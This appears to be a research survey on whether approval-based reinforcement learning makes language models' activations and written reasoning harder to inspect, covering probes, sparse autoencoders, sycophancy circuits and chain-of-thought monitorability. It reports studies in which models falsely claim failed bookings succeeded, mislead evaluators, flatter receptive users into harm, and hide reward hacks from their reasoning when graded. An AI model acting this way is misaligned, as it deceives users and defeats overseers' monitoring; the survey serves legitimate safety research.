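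These percentages are less impressive than they look because the starting model had answered all of these questions wrongly, so any disturbance could only improve its score. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks randomly among the other three will be right a third of the time. A test with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain came from disturbance alone, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

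These features may not be readable, even if they control the model's performance. Shi and colleagues selected them by their effects and did not establish what each one represents. The study is good evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning adds few new features at the middle layer. Researchers who could already name the old features would probably have little new to learn, provided the shared features haven't changed direction.

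### What the fixed dictionary found

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a model through training with a single sparse autoencoder, trained on pooled activations from the starting model and copies of it saved during training (checkpoints). Each feature therefore stands for the same direction at every stage, and its drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

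The study's main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward only if its answer to a maths problem was correct and in a required format. The study examined 13 checkpoints over 600 training steps, using a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were larger near the output, where the greatest drift was 0.060 at layer 27 of 28, compared with 0.013 at layer 6.

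Du and colleagues could say what many of these features responded to. Training amplified features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark the edges of a formula. It suppressed features for the things and units mentioned in a problem, and for connecting phrases. They then steered the starting model, adding the directions of the amplified features to its activations at layer 27:

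| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain from training. The figures in the table imply about 114%, since steering raised the rewarded score by 14.2 points and training raised it by 12.5. The samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

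Whichever figure we use, most of the gain came from better formatting. In one example, the starting model correctly calculated that the answer was 7 but left out the required tag. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

Du and colleagues also found evidence that reward training mostly reinforces abilities the model already has. For a related model, they collected 29 problems that it solved after training but not before. When they let the starting model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that training changes the routing between existing circuits.

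Steering worked much less well for reasoning than for format. When Du and colleagues removed a set of features involved in arithmetic from the trained model, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. But activating those features in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the starting model. An observer could therefore know which features matter for arithmetic without understanding how the model keeps them active.

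The dictionary left 52.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained before training and 53.9% after. It therefore described the trained model almost as well as the original, but captured only about half of the variance in either. It was also fitted to activations taken throughout the model's training, so we can't tell whether a dictionary made before training would still have worked afterwards.

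The choice of dictionary also affects which features researchers find. Du and colleagues matched the most amplified directions across different types of sparse dictionary and found a cosine of about 0.30 between them, well above the 0.05 expected for random directions but far from agreement. The general finding that formatting features grew and content features shrank held for every type.

Reward training can also remove most of a model's written reasoning while leaving its activations legible. In one heavily trained run, the model's answers to its training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving almost no reasoning to inspect. The arithmetic features remained stable, and the model still wrote solutions of normal length to other problems.

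### Small updates and readable activations

The success of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in the Thinking Machines experiments also suggests that reward training needs only a small change to the weights. LoRA adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 3,000 by 3,000 and the update has rank 16, B and A together contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% of the 9 million in W.

Even a low-rank update can make a model less legible. Suppose a layer represents the buyer's hint in its first coordinate, so that its activations are (2, 1) if the buyer hints at the expensive grinder and (−2, 1) if the buyer hints at the cheap one. An update of rank one, the smallest rank any change can have, can subtract the first coordinate from itself. The activations are then (0, 1) in both cases, so the update has erased the hint from the layer. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the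 same update would leave all the others unchanged.

Spectral measures of an update have a similar weakness. They examine a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along different directions. An update that swaps the two coordinates in the example leaves every singular value the same but changes the activations to (1, 2) and (1, −2). A probe on the first coordinate now reads 1 in both cases and fails, although a new probe on the second coordinate would always be right. So neither a low rank nor an unchanged spectrum guarantees that an old probe still works, and a low rank doesn't guarantee that a new one would.

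It is also hard to judge a network's legibility from how strongly its components respond. *Reinforcement learning fine-tuning enhances activation intensity and diversity in the internal circuitry of LLMs* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher activation intensity after online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it generates during training. Direct preference optimisation had weaker or inconsistent effects. A stronger signal may be easier for a probe to detect, but if more pathways carry it, the mechanism may be harder to trace.

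### A circuit for following hints

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the study most relevant to the grinder example. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue towards a wrong answer, such as a user saying they think the answer is B. In the paper, a model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

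To find out why a cue makes a model give up a correct answer, they examined its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They replaced a head's output on the cued question with its output on the same question without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. In instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of eight heads in each model reversed between 69% and 92% of this caving, across four types of cue. Doing the same with eight randomly chosen heads reversed at most 8%.

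Further training does not seem to have created these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied part of the heads' weights from a pretrained model into its instruction-tuned version, the rate of caving rose only from 80% to 81% or 82%. Pretrained models also follow cues if they receive the question as plain text. In a chat format, most of them rarely answer correctly even without a cue, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change and can distort comparisons of models before and after training. In the chat format, tuning seemed to increase caving in four of six models, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

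A small amount of fine-tuning was enough to make the model use the heads in the chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations with no cues in them. The resulting model caved at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single direction to the pretrained model's activations had a similar effect. With that direction added, the model caved on 87% of questions, compared with less than 20% with a random direction.

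This experiment also tested whether knowledge of one model carries over to another. Gupta and colleagues had identified the eight heads in Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama. Intervening on the same heads in the versions they had tuned themselves reversed between 54% and 73% of the caving. A researcher could therefore have reused much of a circuit map from Meta's version on a model trained quite differently. This is better evidence of lasting legibility than a small drift would be, because the tuning had greatly changed the model's behaviour.

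Gupta and colleagues then followed the circuit through the later stages of training in two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which go through direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer it pointed to. This effect grew during the reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant.

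The researchers looked for what had changed by swapping attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier tokens, between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Swapping them in six middle layers moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way towards the other. For example, if a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 30 points before reinforcement learning and by 40 points after it, a swap that moved the earlier model 70% of the way would bring that increase to 37 points.

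The evidence that these particular layers are responsible is somewhat weaker than the evidence that attention matters. In Tülu, swapping some random sets of layers worked about as well as swapping these, so the result failed a test that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. They noticed that those random sets included a layer with one of the circuit's main heads. When they excluded the circuit's layers from the random sets in a second round, none of the 40 new sets moved the effect by as much as 30%.

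This final stage rewarded correct answers, so a hint's influence can grow without any reward for approval. That supports the view that satisfaction rewards are not especially to blame. However, the comparison begins after preference training, so it doesn't show what that stage did to the circuit.

The cue's effect did not change in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so Gupta and colleagues don't conclude that large models are immune. The same caution applies when a probe still works on a model that training has barely changed.

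It is also unclear how far the circuit extends beyond multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, intervening on it reversed only 15.6% of the caving in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where intervening on random heads worked almost as well. A grinder recommendation is a free-form answer, so a researcher who relied on this circuit would probably miss most of the hint's influence.

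### Training on preferences

Sinha and colleagues come closest to testing a satisfaction reward, because they trained models on preferences between answers. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of feedback from AI systems, so even here the approval isn't that of human users. They applied six training methods to each of three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using LoRA updates of rank 16:

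- PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that train a model on answers it generates. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt.
- SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.
- ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning.
- KTO learns from single answers that carry a label of good or bad.

For each model, they trained a probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, using the difference between the activations at the last token of each answer. They also measured performance with MT-Bench, a set of test conversations scored by a language model.

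| Method | Llama-3.2-3B score (6.33 before) | Qwen3-4B score (7.35 before) | Preference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.23 | 7.37 | About the same |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 7.33 | About the same |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 7.35 | Better |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | Better |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | Worse |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | Worse |

In the table, larger gains in approval do not go with worse probes, although we would expect them to if higher approval generally made internals less legible. SimPO brought the largest gain in Llama and left the probe about as good as before, while ORPO badly damaged both models and their probes.

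But this is a weak test of the trade-off. Except under ORPO, no MT-Bench score changed by more than 0.29 points out of 10, in these two models or in the third, SmolLM3-3B. The dispute is about training that raises satisfaction substantially, and by this measure hardly any of these models became more satisfying. The reward could have risen more than the scores suggest, because MT-Bench doesn't measure it directly.

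Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to investigate why some probes got worse. Their version also measures the angle between a feature's directions in the two models, so it can detect rotations that comparing sizes alone would miss. They report that DPO rotated shared features, while ORPO weakened them.

If training rotates a feature by 60 degrees, an old probe along the feature's original direction picks up only half the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. But Sinha and colleagues fitted new probes to the trained models, and a new probe can be fitted to the feature's new direction. If all the activations had rotated together, the new probe would have been as accurate as the old one was before training. For accuracy to fall, the preference signal must have become weaker relative to other activity or harder to separate from it.

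The paper also applies sparse autoencoders from the original models to the trained ones, which is a more direct test of whether old tools still work. The feature it tracks became much less active after ORPO in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM3. This result is hard to rely on because the paper gives feature numbers as high as 15,132 for dictionaries it describes as having 4,096 features, and reports that a median activation fell by 400%.

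Some reward training has weakened probes even where the model's behaviour seemed to improve, according to earlier research that Sinha and colleagues cite.

Their own probe detects whether an answer is the kind raters prefer. We might expect preference training to make this easier to detect, as it did with KTO and GRPO, because a model that represents approval clearly can pursue it more effectively. The grinder model could represent "the buyer will like this answer" clearly while its representation of the buyer's hint became harder to find. A better preference probe therefore doesn't show that researchers can still tell why the model recommended the expensive grinder.

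## Does training on human approval separate what a model represents from what it says?

Suppose a buyer asks the grinder model whether the cheaper machine has steel burrs. The product sheet in the model's prompt lists ceramic ones. Before training on approval, the model answers no. Afterwards it answers yes, and the buyer is pleased. The same change in its answers could go with any of three changes inside the network:

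- The activations still represent the fact, and a probe can read it. The model's statements no longer match what it represents, but its activations are as legible as before, and an overseer with the probe could catch the false answer.
- The activations still carry the fact, but in a form that the probe can't read. They have become less legible.
- The network no longer represents the fact. The model is simply mistaken, and its activations may be perfectly legible.

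Researchers can't tell which of these has happened by counting false answers. They need to measure the model's belief, meaning what it represents as true, separately from its answers to the user. A false claim about burrs is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because it isn't an account of the model's own reasoning. A model that gives a buyer a pleasing but false description of a product may also misdescribe its reasons, but researchers would need to test that separately.

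### Beliefs and claims in an online shop

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into an index that compares a model's beliefs with its claims:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Each statement has a measured belief, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to the statement being true. μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because the index measures indifference to the truth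 and that model's claims would still depend on its beliefs.

Suppose the model's belief that a grinder has steel burrs is 0.9 for five grinders and 0.1 for five others, so σ is 0.4. If it claims steel burrs for only the first five, r = 0.8 / 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If training leads it to claim them for four of the other five as well, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

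The main experiment used a simulated shop. An assistant saw a table of features for three products, while the shopper saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. Liang and colleagues varied whether the cheapest product had the feature, and a second language model classified what the assistant claimed about it. They compared two open models before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The figures show how often each model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

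| Feature in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

More than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating of five, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. This rise makes the experiment a more relevant test of the trade-off than Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where most of the models' scores barely changed.

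The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The trained models made many more claims even when their measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that approval training made the models less committed to reporting the truth without making them much more confused about it.

### How good is the measure of belief?

To measure the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature and took the probability of the first token of its answer. They didn't read beliefs from activations, so the index compares two kinds of output, a sales reply and an answer to a direct question.

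If the model gives most of the probability to "no", information about the missing feature must have reached its last-layer activations, where a good probe could probably find it. But that information may be absent or in a different form while the model is writing the sales reply.

Training can also change a model's multiple-choice answers. Suppose the grinder model keeps making accurate claims, but its answers to the direct question become noisy. Its measured belief is 0.9 for three of the five grinders with steel burrs and two of the five without them, and 0.1 for the rest. The index is then 0.8, although every claim it makes to buyers is true. In the shop, by contrast, the claims themselves departed from the table, but noisier answers could account for part of the 0.285.

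The direct question also allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. When the table left a feature unspecified, neither was right, and a model that represented the feature as unspecified had no way to report that. Products that lacked the feature give clearer evidence, because the correct answer for them was "no".

In a second test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952, but this is weak evidence that it was almost totally indifferent to the truth. The test used only cases in which the assistant's instructions stated a drawback of the product, so an accurate model would have had nearly the same belief every time, leaving little variation from which to calculate a correlation. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.48 for this test, which would give an index of 0.52 by its own formula. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

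Some misleading statements don't affect the index. One shopper wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The table listed the filter for two vacuums but didn't specify it for a third, cheaper one. After RLHF, the assistant recommended the third as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". This could match the model's belief exactly, but it still steers the shopper away from the two vacuums that certainly qualify. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. It became 57.8% more frequent after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the shopper's decision grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale.

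A language model supplied the labels for paltering, a category that people found hard to apply. Human raters' agreement was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the language model matched the majority of ten raters in 70% of cases.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Earlier experiments with human judges had found that approval and accuracy diverged. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

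In the table below, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
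| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. The output became less legible, and this would have happened even if the network's internals had stayed equally readable.

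Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which is good evidence that the flaws in the reward mattered, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the comparison doesn't neatly separate satisfaction rewards from verifiable ones, because the programming reward was itself verifiable. It came from running two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. These results suggest that an incomplete check can teach a model to look right, whether a person or a program carries it out. Gupta and colleagues found that hints gained influence during training on verifiable rewards, which is another reason not to blame approval alone.

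None of this shows what the models represented internally. A model with 7 billion parameters may argue well for a wrong answer because it doesn't represent the answer as wrong, in which case what it says still matches what it represents.

The study did include one test on activations. Earlier researchers had built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and no to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". The probe detected flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method with a small neural network and a search over settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model.

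A mismatch between the probe and the task would explain this result more simply than RLHF making activations illegible. The sleeper agent had learned to switch between good and bad code, and the probe could detect that switch. A model that writes bad code by mistake has no such switch. To measure the effect of RLHF on legibility, researchers would have to train new probes on correct and incorrect programs from the same model, before and after RLHF, and compare their accuracy.

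### Learning from thumbs-up

Paid evaluators try to judge correctness, but a user's thumbs-up may mean only that the user liked the reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ratings with KTO, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

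In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The error message was in its context, so it had access to the truth, but Williams and colleagues didn't use probes to check whether it still represented the failure as it claimed success.

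Their most striking result came from conversations about personal problems such as drug use. They made 98% of the simulated users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to give the 2% that encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by cues in the users' descriptions, such as a remark that the user was easily convinced.

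A model can't treat two kinds of user differently unless its activations differ between them. This model's activations must therefore have carried information about how receptive the user was, and a probe might have found it. Tests of behaviour could easily miss the difference in treatment. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of the receptive 2% of users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model. A researcher who could read "this user is easily convinced" from the activations would have had a better chance of finding the problem than one who read samples of the model's replies.

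Filtering the training data with another language model reduced some of the harm but made some of it subtler. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then steered users away from booking. Comparing the model's beliefs with its claims would miss this behavior. The model also wrote reasoning that presented its harmful advice as good for the user, although it hadn't written any reasoning during training.

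The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, the largest trained in any of these studies, but their experiments involved no real users.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 provides some confirmation from a deployed model, because its reward included users' ratings. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The sycophancy was also general enough that OpenAI acted within days, whereas finding it might have taken much longer if GPT-4o had learned to flatter only the most receptive 2% of its users. Like Williams and colleagues' experiment, the episode is evidence about what the model said but not about what its activations represented.

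### Which kinds of trustworthiness rose and fell?

A reward for general approval needn't affect all of a model's good qualities the same way. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then continued with either PPO or DPO, and tested it at every stage.

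| Aspect | What they tested | Average change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising morally wrong actions | 31% better | Both |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Picking the true answer from a list | 25% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked it to protect | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |
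| Toxicity | Continuing offensive text | No clear change | Neither |

Ethics improved most because it was closest to what the raters had judged. Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because training on helpfulness makes a model more likely to agree with whatever the user says.

Most of the loss of truthfulness came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained to maximise a reward. This weakens the case against satisfaction rewards in particular. Human approval still played a part, because the models copied answers that people had approved.

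*Machine Bullshit* uses a model's multiple-choice answers as a sign of what it believes, although Li and colleagues treat such answers as something the model says. If preference training can make these answers less accurate, it may also distort the measure of belief. The distortion is probably smaller in the simulated shop, where the answer was in the prompt and the model didn't have to recall it.

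In the first version of *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) also looked at activations, training probes to tell from the last layer whether a prompt was toxic. Among the larger models, supervised fine-tuning and PPO made toxicity easier to detect. Here, training on approval seems to have made one property of the input more legible, although the probes didn't test whether the model's statements matched its beliefs. The finding also needs repeating, because some other results changed between versions. In the first, DPO made Pythia-6.9B worse at recognising wrong actions, while in the second it improved average recognition across models.

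### What does a satisfaction reward pay for?

Training reinforces a false answer about burrs only if the reward model scores it above a true one. Researchers can look for such preferences by examining the reward model itself. In Skywork, one of the two open reward models that *reward-lens* examines, a single linear layer turns the final activations h into the score,

r = w · h + b,

so the vector w is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The study derived directions for six concepts by comparing activations on contrasting answers, and measured the cosine between each direction and w.

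Agreement had the highest cosine, at 0.34, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. But all six concepts had cosines of at least 0.24, including confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25), which are nearly opposites. The directions may therefore share something more general, such as being a fuller answer, that accounts for much of the alignment. That would weaken the evidence that Skywork rewards agreement in particular.

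The study also added each direction to the activations and found that the score rose in a straight line, by about 1 for each unit of agreement. For every concept, the slope was close to 2.9 times the cosine. We would expect this if the added vector passes almost unchanged to a linear output, so this test provides little independent evidence. The other reward model, ArmoRM, combines scores for 19 objectives in a way that depends on the prompt, so it has no single direction of this kind. The study used the average of the 19 directions instead, and no concept's cosine with that average exceeded 0.08. When the study scored actual answers, both reward models gave the less sycophantic one a higher score, but the study tried only two pairs, so whether these models favour flattery remains an open question.

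*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences in words instead. Its method, ARGO, trains a model to write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, that would make a language model judge answers as the reward model does. The training minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of preferences. Suppose the reward model gives the answer recommending the expensive grinder a 73% chance of winning. A rubric under which the judge also gives 73% has no error on that pair, while one that leaves the judge at 50% has an error of 0.11 nats.

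Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two OpenAI reward models. One had learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubrics ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and rated such results highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. They also favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and confidently confirmed the user's hint. Training the grinder model on such a reward would favour recommending the machine the buyer hinted at. Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimising for these preferences could amplify flattery of the kind seen in GPT-4o.

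The rubrics are summaries and leave a good deal out. In about 76% of held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which answer the ordinary users' reward model would score higher, compared with 50% for guessing. They describe how the reward model scores answers, but its internal mechanism could be quite different.

The second reward model had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. Its rubrics put more weight on accuracy and penalised both invented details and claims that the assistant had done something it hadn't, such as sending an email. Such a reward could have discouraged the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment if the raters could see that the booking had failed. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, so their preferences explain only part of the contrast between the rubrics. Still, both reward models produce a single number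 for approval, and how strongly that number pushes a model to contradict what it represents internally may depend heavily on who is approving and what they can check.

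## Has the written reasoning of recent models become harder to monitor, and is reward the cause?

An overseer can catch a model telling a buyer something false if its chain of thought reveals the falsehood. Developers already depend on this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors the chains of thought of Astra and similar models whenever it uses them internally. If training makes the chain of thought less revealing, this safeguard weakens, even if the activations stay as readable as before.

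Written reasoning was an incomplete record well before 2026. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward for correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

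### Scoring a monitor

The hint test measures faithfulness. OpenAI has since measured monitorability, the looser standard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations with 24 environments. The monitor is usually another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, so the scores depend on the reader as well as the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three kinds of test:

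- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding the user's opinion, and see whether the behaviour changes. The monitor has to tell whether the addition influenced the model.
- A process test uses problems with hard-to-guess answers and only a few known solutions. For instance, a model that correctly works out a muon's speed from its lifetime almost certainly used time dilation or an equivalent idea, and the monitor has to find that step.
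- In an outcome test, the behaviour leaves definite evidence. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose the grinder model follows the buyer's hint in 40 of 100 answers, and a monitor flags 36 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60. Both rates are then 0.9, and the score is 0.81. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags every answer scores 0.

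F1, a more common measure, would make it difficult to compare models because it also depends on how often each model misbehaves. In the example, F1 is 0.88. If the model followed the hint in only 40 of 1,000 answers and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, F1 would fall to 0.42, while g-mean² would still be 0.81. This matters for a comparison across training because training changes how often a model misbehaves.

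Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose the grinder model recommends the expensive machine 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the recommendations that match it, but we can't tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor a sensitivity of 1 if it flags at least 71% of them. If it flags only 50%, its sensitivity is 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.71. They multiply the sensitivity by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint. If those rates are 0.90 and 0.95, the final score is about 0.65.

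The adjustment is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise picks among four grinders at random, its recommendations also match the hint 85% of the time, but the hint causes 94% of those matches. A monitor could miss a quarter of the recommendations caused by the hint and still receive the maximum sensitivity score.

### Two training runs at OpenAI

Guan and colleagues found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor.

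OpenAI then scored copies of two models, early versions of OpenAI o3 and of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, saved at different points in their reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a marked fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but cautioned that it had only two data points.

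In both runs, monitorability largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning, so the early gain may have come from the model writing more. A reward that penalized length could reverse that gain. Guan and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to teach models to compress their reasoning, and they list length penalties among the reasons monitorability might decline. A length penalty could have this effect even if the reward didn't measure anyone's approval.

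The length of the reasoning is also partly a commercial decision. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it cost more to run, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

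OpenAI has since released some of the suite's datasets and code and added the suite's results to the system cards (safety reports) of several earlier models, which makes later declines easier to see.

### Can a model control its reasoning text?

A monitor is less trustworthy if the model can shape what the monitor reads. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a standard problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. OpenAI regards a low score as good news because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked probably can't reshape it to mislead a monitor.

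OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

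Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning text, while longer reasoning and more training were associated with less. Controllability fell more than tenfold during the training of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model that learned from a verifiable reward on maths problems. Reinforcement learning therefore seemed, on this evidence, to make reasoning text safer to rely on. But OpenAI said it did not understand why control was so poor or know whether this would last.

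### When the reward can see the reasoning

OpenAI avoids grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out and keep misbehaving. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its tests, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this training pressure would make reasoning harder to monitor.

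The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about the incident. That seems reasonable, but an earlier experiment by Guan and colleagues shows why some concern should remain. They deliberately penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, and found a small decline in only one of the 13 evaluations. They think the effect was weak because those topics seldom came up during training. Penalising a few specific topics can therefore leave the average across a set of evaluations almost unchanged.

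Google has reported a larger effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card of Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run in which the reward did apply to the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. Such words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward.

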